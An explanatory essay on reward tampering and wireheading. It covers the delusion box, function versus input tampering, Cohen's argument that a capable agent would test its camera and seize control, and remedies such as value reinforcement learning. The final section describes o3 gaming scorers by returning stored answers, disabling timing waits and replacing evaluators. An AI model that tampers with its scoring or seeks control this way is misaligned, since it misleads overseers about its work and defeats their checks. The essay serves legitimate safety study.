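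The bound gives the latest point at which the agent switches, but the agent may switch much earlier. The calculation assumes that the agent would receive the full reward for honest work in a world without a box. If it received r for honest work in both kinds of world, and nothing for a failed attempt to use the box, it would switch as soon as P exceeded r. An agent with r = 0 would try the box if it thought there was any chance that the box existed.

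The argument does not show that an agent will ever become this sure. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its world and that its estimate of P is as high as the argument needs. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

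The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. It can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. If the box can display success in n steps, using it is worth at least P × 2^(−n). If reaching the goal in the inner environment takes m steps, doing so is worth at most 2^(−m). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 2^(n − m), if not sooner. If the box needs 3 steps and the real task needs 10, this threshold is 1/128. If the real task needs 4 steps, it is 1/2. If both need 3, it is 1, and we can no longer conclude that the agent will use the box.

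The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns how its world works. Ring and Orseau argue that it makes fewer mistakes learning that its world contains some kind of box than learning exactly which world it is in. Once it believes the box exists, it can program the box to show it the same observation forever, and predict that observation every time. This hides the inner environment, which might have surprised it.

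The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many environments as possible. It gains little from a program it wrote itself, because the output does not help it tell one world with a box from another. Only observations of the inner environment can do that, so the agent keeps looking at it. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it may still do so occasionally.

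In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that the argument may depend on the box being unable to produce random observations. If the agent's program for the box could generate randomness, it might surprise the agent endlessly. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, but such an agent would be of limited use to someone who wanted diamonds moved, because it would push a diamond only if it expected to learn something.

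### What the agent in the box believes

A reward-maximising agent that uses the delusion box need not end up with false beliefs, despite the box's name. Its observation has two parts, a reward and other information about the world, and the agent can program the box to change only the reward. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

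The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have no separate reward to overwrite, so they have to replace their observations and blind themselves. Ring and Orseau think this is closer to what drugs do to people. Yet even these agents need not be wrong about their situation. Their histories contain their own actions, including the programs they wrote for the box, so a goal-seeking agent can work out that it made the display it is watching. Knowing this does not lower its utility, which depends only on what the display shows.

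All three agents choose the box because they correctly predict its effects. A more accurate self-model would not deter them, so their failure is evaluative by the test introduced at the start.

### Where the box sits

A delusion box can be function tampering or input tampering, depending on which signal it changes. In the room with the rocks, a camera sends an image to a program, and the program sends a reward to the agent. The agent could install a box at several points.

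| Position of the box | What it changes | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Between the program and the agent | The reward after the program has computed it | Function tampering |
| Between the camera and the program | The image from which the program computes the reward | Input tampering |
| Around the agent and the program together | Everything that either of them receives from the room | Input tampering |

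Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so the box sits between the program and the agent. The goal-seeking agent uses its own function to check its observations for success, and the box falsifies that function's input without changing the function. Using the box is therefore a different kind of tampering for each agent, although the formula for o_t is the same.

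Everitt and Hutter have modelled the delusion box in two ways. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), they describe a chess judge who sees the board and sends out a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward passes through a "self-delusion function", which they attribute to Ring and Orseau, before it reaches the agent. If the agent has modified its reward sensor to always report 1, this function turns any reward into 1. The judge still evaluates the board correctly, so in the present terminology the agent has tampered with the reward function's output. In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, they instead imagine an AI that builds a delusion box around itself and its reward function. They list this case under input tampering, because the box controls what the reward function receives.

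Which remedy works depends on where the box is. A current-reward-function agent gains nothing from a box between the program and itself, because the box would change a number the agent never uses. To remove the incentive for a box between the camera and the program, designers would have to base the reward on the agent's history or beliefs.

The 2016 paper also proposes a remedy for a delusion box on the reward signal. For each state that an action might lead to, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward that the true utility function, which it does not fully know, would give. In an undisturbed state the two predictions agree. Suppose the possible rewards in chess are 1, 0 and −1, and the agent has no idea which positions win. It then gives the true reward a one-in-three chance of being 1, but predicts that it would certainly observe a 1 if it rigged its sensor. The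 design forbids any action that could lead to a state where the predictions differ, so it rules out rigging the sensor. Designers do not have to list the forms of tampering in advance, but they must make the predictions agree in all undisturbed states, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this robustly.

Without the restriction, this agent would rig the sensor just as a standard RL agent would, and it would predict perfectly what the rigged sensor would report.

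### Rats with electrodes

Many researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain can work as a reward.

They found the effect by accident, when an electrode missed its target in one rat. Olds described it two years later in an article for *Scientific American*, part of which appears on HedWeb's *James Olds* page. The experimenters gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to a certain corner of a box, and it kept coming back for more. They then starved a rat for a day and put it on a T-shaped platform with food at both ends of the crossbar. They stimulated its brain halfway along the right arm, and it always stopped there instead of going on to the food.

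In later experiments, the rats could stimulate themselves by stepping on a pedal. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that a rat pressed an unconnected pedal about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. When the pedal delivered a rewarding current, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and with electrodes in one part of the midbrain it reached 7,000. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, tolerating far more painful shocks than hungry rats did to reach food.

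Everitt and Hutter write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but this was not true of every rat. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward seemed to have enough after a while. One of them pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had access for only one hour a day, and the same number of times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

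The word "wirehead" also appears in science fiction. In Larry Niven's novels, according to the Larry Niven Wiki, wireheads are "current addicts" who connect a wire in their heads to a power source to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre. In Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* (1982), a character has tried to kill herself this way, which can be fatal because the constant pleasure overrides the desire for food and drink.

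AI researchers use "wireheading" in several senses. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a simulation platform for AIXI and similar agents, it means that an agent takes direct control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. Everitt and Hutter's 2021 paper uses it more narrowly, for tampering with the program that computes the reward or with its output. Demski and Garrabrant use it for an agent that seizes its reward button. They also consider replacing the button with a black box inside the agent that determines rewards and penalizes any attempt to modify the box. They expect that an agent that wants high output from the box would still try to hack it.

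Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the experiments on rats, but only for reward-maximising agents. In both cases, an action increases the reward the animal or agent receives. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds exactly to the wire, so for them he regards the box as a natural extrapolation of those experiments.

### Which kind of tampering the rats, drugs and virtual reality are

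Everitt and Hutter list the rats' electrodes under function tampering because the current directly increases "reward". This is plausible, but it depends on where the reward function is in a rat's brain. Olds thought that the current excites cells that normally take part in the effects of food and sex. If those cells signal the arrival of food to another part of the brain, which then computes the reward, the current falsifies an input, like a picture taped over a lens. If they carry a reward that the brain has already computed, the current overwrites an output. The pedal-pressing rates don't distinguish between these cases, since the rat would press the pedal in both.

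Engineers can usually say where a reward program begins and ends because they wrote it, but nobody has marked this boundary in a rat. A rat also has no designer whose intentions could make the stimulation inappropriate, unless we treat evolution as one. The experimenters implanted the electrode and connected it to the pedal, and the rat only pressed the pedal, like an agent stepping on a tile that somebody else has put on the board.

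The rat did not need to know any of this. With an electrode in the right place, it learned to press the pedal within a minute or two, and it only had to learn that pressing the pedal was followed by something it wanted. This was true, so its behaviour did not depend on a false prediction.

Everitt and Hutter also class hedonic drugs as function tampering, since they increase pleasure directly. But drugs can affect a reward process in other ways. Hibbard explains that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would change his motives, so that he would no longer value his health or his relations with his wife and other people close to him. He judges that outcome by his present motives and finds it bad. A TI-considering agent walks around the user for the same reason. Hibbard is worried about a drug that changes the reward function itself.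 A drug that only produced pleasure for an evening would change the function's output, and a hallucinogen that made an empty room look full of diamonds would falsify its input.

Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking it. If an AI system learned its goals from people's preferences and gave them this drug, it would be tampering with its feedback. So we can't tell which kind of tampering something involves just because it's called a drug.

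Virtual reality is a clearer case. Everitt and Hutter describe it as input tampering, because people use it partly to make their own reward functions respond as though to a more interesting place. The headset changes what reaches the eyes and ears, but not the process that turns sights and sounds into enjoyment.

In a footnote to their 2016 paper, they make a related comparison with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user the most pleasant delusions but make that person useless to the real world. They say that an RL agent would enter the machine, while an agent whose utility depends on the actual state of the world would not. Both agents could fully understand the machine. Likewise, someone in a virtual-reality headset usually knows that the cliff they see is an image and may still enjoy the thrill.

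### Six places to interfere

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses "wireheading" broadly and divides it by the part of the process that the agent changes. It starts with AIXI, which has no access to its own internal parts, and presents a series of diagrams in which the agent can access more and more of them.

In the first diagram, the state of the world produces an observation and a reward signal. The agent can interfere with both but gains only by changing the reward signal, because the reward does not depend on the observation. The second diagram adds the reward function and the observation function that produce them. A human sets both functions before the agent starts. The agent now has an incentive to change the reward function, for example so that every state earns the maximum reward, but it still has no incentive to change the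 observation function.

The third diagram is more realistic because the reward depends on what the agent observes. The agent then has an incentive to falsify the observation, for instance by replacing a camera's image file, or to change the observation function, for instance by covering the lens. In the fourth diagram, the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, so the agent may gain by overwriting a belief or changing the rule that updates its beliefs.

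The table sorts these points of interference by kind of tampering and shows whether, in the diagrams, the agent can gain by changing each one. The bracketed entries follow from the arrows, since observations still affect the reward through the beliefs.

| What the agent changes | Kind of tampering | Reward from the state | Reward from observations | Reward from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
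| Reward function | Function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observation | Input | No | Yes | (Yes) |
| Observation function | Input | No | Yes | (Yes) |
| Belief | Input | Not in the diagram | Not in the diagram | Yes |
| Belief update | Input | Not in the diagram | Not in the diagram | Yes |

"No" in this table refers only to direct gain. An agent may still want to change its observations to get better information, for example by wiping its camera lens. Majha and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that an agent might improve its observation function to collect better data.

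Feedback tampering is not among the six points because the human in these diagrams sets the functions at the start and then does nothing more. Majha and colleagues conjecture that an agent's goals can diverge from its designer's only through wireheading or specification gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function. Misgeneralisation seems to be a counterexample, since it can happen even when the feedback is correct.

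They tested four of the six points in AIXIjs, using an approximation of AIXI that plans by sampling possible futures. The agent moves around a square grid, seven to twenty tiles wide, looking for a dispenser that pays a high reward with a certain probability. It pays a small penalty for each move and a larger one for walking into a wall. It knows from the start where everything is except the dispenser. The grid also contains a blue tile, which has a different effect in each demonstration:

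- It replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that the software handles reliably, about 10^16. (This demonstration was already part of AIXIjs.)
- It changes the reward function so that every state earns the maximum.
- It replaces all later observations, so that the agent sees itself surrounded by dispensers wherever it goes.
- It changes the observation function so that every location looks as though it contains a dispenser.

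The agent went for the blue tile in all four demonstrations when the researchers let it plan far enough ahead. With less computing power, it did not always find the opportunity.

These results are weak evidence about how likely tampering is. The researchers placed a single tile within easy reach that carried out the tampering, so the agent did not need to discover how its reward process was built or find a way into it. According to the documentation for the original AIXIjs demonstration, wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for a reward maximiser. The demonstrations do confirm that the same planner will tamper in any of these ways if doing so yields more reward, and that an agent that doesn't tamper may just not be looking far enough ahead. The researchers did not build a demonstration for beliefs.

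### An agent that edits its own beliefs

Hibbard's remedy for input tampering bases the agent's utility on its model of the world. Majha and colleagues ask whether such an agent would tamper with the model instead. They describe a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how clean it believes the room to be. Closing its eyes would not raise its reward, but if it can inspect and modify its memory, it might overwrite the stored belief with "clean" or replace the subroutine that updates its beliefs with one that always returns "clean". Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether a robot that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have an incentive to do this.

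Whether the robot gains by writing "clean" in its memory depends on which belief it uses to score its plans. Suppose the penalty for a dirty room is −1. If the robot maximises the rewards it will actually receive, which depend on what is in its memory at the time, the edit raises its reward from −1 to 0. If it instead scores each plan by the belief its present model would produce from the whole sequence of events, including the edit, the score is still −1. Under that model, the room is dirty and the robot has written "clean" in its memory. Everitt and Hutter's TI-ignoring belief-based agent scores its plans the second way.

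The robot that edits its memory ends up with a false belief, but only after deciding to acquire one. When it decides, it knows that the room is dirty, where the belief is stored and what the edit will do, so the failure is evaluative. Predictive failures may follow. If the edit also erases the record of the change, the robot may later trust a memory that it should not, and make bad decisions because it is wrong about its own implementation.

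### Defining wireheading by comparison with an outsider

Majha and colleagues also offer a formal definition, which compares an agent with an imaginary outsider. The outsider is "dualistic", meaning that its actions can affect the state of the world but nothing else in the diagram. An agent that can also affect its observations, rewards or beliefs is "partially embedded". For an environment q, let Π_D(q) be the set of policies for the dualistic agent and Π_P(q) the set for the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if

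Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

for every environment q, apart from a class that they set aside as simple. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never have a policy in common. Informally, an agent is vulnerable if access to its own internal parts makes it behave differently.

The definition applies to any kind of agent and does not require anyone to inspect the agent's reward function. However, Majha and colleagues admit that it may count some desirable behaviour as wireheading, such as repairing a badly specified reward function or improving a sensor. They also don't know how to tell reliably whether a vulnerable agent is strongly vulnerable.

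The definition also requires the policies to differ in every environment that is not simple, so an agent that tampered in all but one of them would not meet it. Another problem is that it leaves out the agent's reasons for acting. Majha and colleagues say that an embedded agent is wireheading if it acts on anything other than the state. That would include the robot that floods the cabinet without knowing that its reward computer is inside. Everitt and Hutter can call the flooding an accident because they ask what the agent stands to gain.

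Another difficulty with the definition is that it depends on what the modeller counts as part of the state. Majha and colleagues class AIXI as dualistic because it can influence its observations and rewards only through the state. Ring and Orseau treat a world with a delusion box as an ordinary environment, except that the agent can modify its inputs there. AIXI can plan over such a world as it does over any computable environment, and it will use the box once it is sure enough that the box exists. AIXI is still dualistic if we draw the box as part of the state. But if we draw the box as a separate node between the state and the observation, AIXI becomes partially embedded and counts as wireheading, even though its program and behaviour are the same.

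## The screen and the camera: what the agent takes its reward to be

Ring and Orseau's agents may be unsure whether their world contains a delusion box. An agent can also be unsure what its reward measures, even if nothing has ever interfered with the reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a capable agent would try to find out, and that what it learned would lead it to tamper.

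Their thought experiment assumes that the designers already know exactly what they want. A magic box has a screen that always accurately shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The designers point a camera at the screen, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. Nobody gives the agent a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

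Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, went through the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

- The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the screen.
- The proximal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera reads.

"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. As long as nothing comes between the screen and the camera, the two numbers are the same and both hypotheses fit the agent's experience perfectly. More experience of the same kind would not help the agent choose between them.

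### The test with a piece of paper

The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by making the two numbers differ. For example, it could hold a piece of paper with "0.9" on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.4.

| Hypothesis | Expected reward without the paper | Expected reward with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Proximal | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent receives 0.9, because the program reads whatever number is in the image. This refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number in the camera's image. If it had received 0.4, it would have rejected the proximal hypothesis and kept trying to improve the world. But this cannot happen with this equipment, because the reward always passes through the camera.

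The agent can therefore learn that its reward does not depend on the screen, but it can never learn that its reward depends only on the screen. Cohen and his co-authors make the general point in their abstract. If designers send a large reward to show they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

The signal passes through more steps after the camera, so the agent might also suppose that its reward equals the number sent down the wire from the program, or the value in a certain memory cell. "Proximal" covers all such hypotheses, and the agent could run further tests to choose between them.

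Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a similar difficulty for an agent whose designers want it to care about a hidden variable in its environment. The agent has only sense data to go by. A sufficiently advanced agent could put a television screen in front of any of its sensors, so no simple function of that data would always show that it had achieved the goal.

Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that a modified proximal hypothesis would still fit, namely that the reward equals the number the camera reads whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is more complicated than the original, so an agent that prefers simple explanations would find it less plausible. Cohen wants researchers to find out whether designers could make it so complicated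 that the agent never considers it.

### Six assumptions

Cohen gives six assumptions in the interview. The table states them briefly, with cases in which each might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. | A narrow system that can do its one task without working out what the task is |
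| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | A pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result it finds plausible |
| 3. It does not consider the distal hypothesis far more plausible than the proximal one from the start. | A chess program |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs little. | A short-sighted agent, for which a test takes up much of the time it cares about |
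| 5. Its actions are rich enough for it to be able to take over the world. | An agent that can only show text to an operator in a sealed room, and cares only about rewards it gets before the operator leaves |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. | Cohen gives no exception |

A calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work. If the proximal hypothesis is true, it could get 1 per step by covering the camera, 0.4 more than from honest work. A test takes one step and reduces its expected reward by at most 0.6.

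| Probability of the proximal hypothesis | Steps left after the test | Expected gain from knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.01 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.02 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 0.0000004 |

Only the agent in the top row has a clear reason to run the test. The agent in the middle row is too short-sighted, and the one in the bottom row is too sure of the distal hypothesis.

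The third assumption, that the proximal hypothesis is plausible from the start, seems to matter most, because whether it holds depends on the task. The first two describe competence, which designers want anyway, and a clever agent with a long future can usually find a test that sacrifices little reward. A chess program can explain its rewards with the hypothesis that it gets them for winning. The alternative is that it is on a planet with a computer that simulates its games, and that it could somehow make the computer report a win without winning. This hypothesis is much more complicated, and the program could hardly test it with chess moves. An agent that does general work in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to its model of the world.

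The first four assumptions are enough to give the agent a motive to tamper, and the last two concern how far it would go. Cohen thinks that an agent that merely covered its camera would soon be switched off and so get little reward in the long run. He therefore expects a capable agent to secure control first. In an article for The Decoder, he and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to make its future reward more certain, because asteroids, cosmic rays or people might still damage the camera. It would seek all the usable energy on Earth for this, leaving none for people to live on. This conclusion requires much more than a motive to tamper, since the agent must also have an almost unlimited planning horizon and be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it.

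### Which kind of tampering it is

Holding a piece of paper in front of the camera is input tampering. The program still reads numbers correctly, but the image no longer depends on the screen. This agent behaves like the one that taped pictures of diamonds over its lens, except that this agent first had to find out that the tampering would work.

If the agent concluded from its tests that its reward was the wire or the memory cell, it would instead overwrite the program's output, which is function tampering. The kind of tampering therefore depends on which link in the chain the agent takes to be its reward.

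Cohen also describes a version that leads to feedback tampering. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches what people do, infers their goal and pursues it. It might correctly infer that people act to bring about good results and avoid harm. But their recorded actions also reliably cause human-like actions to be entered into the agent's machine. If the agent took this to be the goal, it would seize the machine and enter such actions itself. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat less likely to take this hypothesis seriously than the proximal hypothesis about reward.

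### An error that protects

An agent that accepts the distal hypothesis has a false belief about its own hardware until it runs the test. If asked what reward it would get with the paper in front of its camera, it would predict 0.4, but the correct answer is 0.9. This mistake keeps it from tampering, because it expects to gain nothing by covering the camera. It tries to raise the number on the screen, which in the thought experiment it can do only by improving the world. Cohen accepts that this would be good behaviour by definition, but adds that the agent might still seek power to make sure things go well.

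If we correct the agent's self-model but leave its objective unchanged, the agent starts to tamper, which its false prediction had been preventing. By the test introduced at the start, this tampering is an evaluative failure.

The TI-ignoring agent also behaved well because of a false premise about itself. But its designers can build it to plan from that premise whatever it learns, whereas the agent with the camera will give up the distal hypothesis as soon as it observes something that contradicts it. It might not even need to run a test, because a sticky note with a number on it could fall across the lens by accident, and the agent would notice which number its reward matched. The better an agent is at learning about its surroundings, the less its designers can rely on this kind of ignorance.

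Another agent might behave the same way without being mistaken. It knows that its reward comes through the camera and that a piece of paper in front of the lens would change that reward, but it cares only about the number on the screen being high. Hibbard's agents, which judge their success by a model of the world, are like this. We could not tell the two agents apart until something covered the lens. The mistaken agent would then revise its belief about what it was pursuing, while the other would clear the lens.

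Cohen regards this as partly a difference in wording. He says it makes no difference whether we say a chess program believes its reward comes from winning or just wants to win, as long as the program is completely certain of that belief. This seems right for a program that will never encounter contrary evidence, but for an agent that might, the difference determines whether it will tamper.

### Whether trained agents want reward

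Hear This Idea also asked Cohen about an objection from Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who argued in 2022 that reward is not what trained agents optimise. Turner is mainly concerned with policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. These methods use reward in a formula that adjusts a neural network's weights, making the network more likely to repeat the computations that led to the reward. The network does not have to represent reward at all, let alone want it.

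Turner gives the example of a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and each press strengthens whatever the robot was "thinking" at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish would therefore leave the button alone. Hibbard gave a similar reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict.

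Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this favours agents that want anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as agents that want reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people primarily care about other things.

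Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved to make full use of them. A reinforcement learning system with a model of the world could train on imagined cases of this kind before they arose.

His main reply concerns agents that have to learn new tasks. He imagines one that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few rounds of each game what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. This observation reaches the agent through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. The argument holds whether or not we call the observation "reward".

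A similar disagreement arises over an agent that was trained to reach a star always on the right of the screen, and is then put in a game with the star on the left. It may have learned to go right rather than to reach the star. Cohen expects a competent agent to try one possibility and correct itself according to the reward, but this works only if the agent still receives reward after training. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent tries to bring about and the measure of success it learned from. If training stops before people start using the agent, it continues to pursue the states but no longer learns from the measure. Cohen's argument applies more directly to an agent that keeps learning while it pursues the states, as people do, because it can still revise what it pursues in response to a surprising reward.

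Other critics have questioned how many systems Turner's argument covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. One example is an algorithm that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and Turner accepts that AIXI would optimise its reward. Turner's objection therefore makes it less certain that ordinary training will produce agents that maximise reward, but it does not affect the results about standard RL agents, which do so by definition.

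In 2022, Turner expected that an agent would not think about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen such thoughts until the agent already cared about other things. By 2025, he had accepted that this does not hold for language models, because they are trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text claims that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and the models may come to act accordingly. He now thinks it more likely that a model will pursue reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce this by itself.

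Turner also denies that the frequent gaming of tests by language models refutes him. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to a programming test has found an unintended way to pass, but may have no interest in the reward itself. He counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. His critics take the same behaviour as evidence that the models are optimising reward. It is hard to settle this by reading a model's reasoning, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward might just mean doing well. (Experiments in which language models can interfere with their own scoring provide more direct evidence.)

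In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot has an extremely strong bias towards the distal hypothesis, so Cohen and Turner mostly disagree about the third assumption. Turner thinks training will often produce this bias, because a network learns about its task while doing it. Cohen thinks a bias strong enough to survive contrary evidence would make a general agent less capable. Neither has shown how strong the bias would be in a trained system that keeps learning.

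### Treating reward as evidence

Designers could also try to build an agent that does not take any reward signal as its goal. In one such design, called value reinforcement learning, the agent uses its rewards as evidence about a true utility function, which scores states of the world. The design includes the restriction that Everitt and Hutter proposed in 2016, which stops a chess agent from rigging its reward sensor.

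The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s. C(u) is the probability, before it sees the reward, that u is the true utility function. C also implies a probability C(r | s) that the true utility of s is r. When the agent observes a reward, it updates C by Bayes' rule, ruling out every utility function that assigns the current state a value other than that reward.

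The agent needs the restriction because it concludes that its present state is worth whatever reward it observes. After observing a reward of 1, for example, it keeps only utility functions that give that state a score of 1.

Everitt and Hutter give an example in which a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 to the neutral position. The first, with probability 2/3, gives −1 to a loss, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives 1. The agent can also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1 whatever happens.

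| Plan | Expected utility | Does the restriction allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor intact | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor intact | 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose, sensor rigged to report 1 | 1 | No |

An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and tampers with its sensor to get a reward of 1. It then treats that reward as proof that the less likely utility function is the true one, and that function assigns a high value to losing.

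The restriction allows an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

For a loss with a rigged sensor and r = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/3, so the agent takes the neutral position instead.

The restriction implies that the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about the true utility function in any particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. An agent that rigs its sensor is like someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the allowed actions, the agent picks the one that leads to the best states by its current beliefs about utility, so it gains nothing by choosing which evidence it will see.

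They also tested the design in a toy model with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor conditions. A standard RL agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent worked out C from its reward predictions in two states that the researchers knew to be undisturbed. Under most settings, the restriction allowed it to choose only states with an intact sensor. However, the test was simple because the agent could go directly to any state and acted only once.

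The restriction does not rule out every rigged sensor. In the neutral position, for example, it allows a sensor stuck at 0, because the agent expected to see a 0 anyway. If the two utility functions were equally likely, it would also allow a sensor that swapped 1 and −1, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The agent has no incentive to rig its sensor in these ways, but the restriction would not stop it from doing so by accident.

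The proof covers only one action followed by one reward. Later work by Armstrong and colleagues gives some reason for caution about longer sequences. Their chess agent could not change which side it expected to favour but still gained by pressing a switch that made it want to lose. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend their restriction to an agent that keeps acting and learning.

The proximal hypothesis can also reappear among the candidate utility functions. Everitt and Hutter describe a function that scores each state by the reward the agent's sensor would report there, even if the sensor has been rigged. This function fits every reward the agent could ever observe, so evidence never rules it out. They suggest that it may do little harm if its initial probability is low enough, or that designers could admit only functions that ignore the sensor's condition. Either way, the designers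 have to decide against the proximal hypothesis before the agent starts learning, deliberately making Cohen's third assumption false instead of hoping that training will do so.

The restriction works only if the agent understands its sensor. If the agent did not realise that an action would rig the sensor, its two predictions might agree and the restriction would allow the action. This agent does not depend on a mistake about its hardware, unlike the agent that wrongly believes the distal hypothesis.

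## Language models that interfere with their own scoring

Developers now train language models on many programming tasks that a computer can score. In a typical task, the model tries to repair a program and receives a reward if a set of tests then passes. The tests, the files they read and the script that adds up the results form the reward process. These are often on the same computer as the program, so the model can reach them, much as the agent in the gridworld can reach the tiles that hold its weights.

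Early evidence of tampering came from situations that researchers built to allow it. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an investigation of reward tampering in language models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites it as evidence that advanced models can perform weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. Since 2025, much of the evidence has come from ordinary tests of ability, whose designers were trying to prevent cheating.

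### What o3 did to its scorers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets them tasks in software development and AI research. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how several models cheated on these tasks. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3 model.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer computed the correct answer in advance and compared the program's output with it. o3's program found this stored answer and returned it. The program also disabled the step that makes the scorer's clock wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another example, o3 changed the comparison between its output and the correct answer so that they always counted as equal. In a third, o3 was solving programming-contest problems and replaced the program that evaluated its solutions with one that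 always reported success.

Replacing the evaluator is function tampering, because the evaluator computes the score. Disabling the wait is input tampering. The scorer still gave more credit to faster programs, but the time it received no longer depended on how long the program ran, so a program that took ten times as long would have produced the same reading.

The altered comparison is harder to classify because o3 didn't change the scoring script. The script relied on a comparison operation defined elsewhere, and o3 changed how that operation handled the model's output. This seems best classified as function tampering, since comparing the two answers is a step in computing the score. But someone who counted only the script as the reward function would call it input tampering. The same difficulty arose with the rats, although in o3's case engineers wrote every part of the mechanism.

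### Scoring rules and measurements

A scorer usually reads several files, and changing one of them can be reward-function tampering or reward-input tampering, depending on what the file contains. Expected outputs determine what earns a reward, as the weights Θ_t do in the gridworld, so a model that edits them tampers with the reward function. Measurements and logs record what the model has done, so a model that falsifies them tampers with the input, even if they are in the same folder as the expected outputs.

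*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists two behaviours that count as function tampering here. The model may alter the harness (the software that runs the tests), or it may alter the tests or their expected outputs, for example by weakening a condition or marking a test to be skipped. The Qwen Team add that not every change to the harness is cheating, because a programmer may have a legitimate reason to skip a test that is incompatible with a particular system. As in Everitt and Hutter's definition, we must know what the designers expected before we can call a change tampering.

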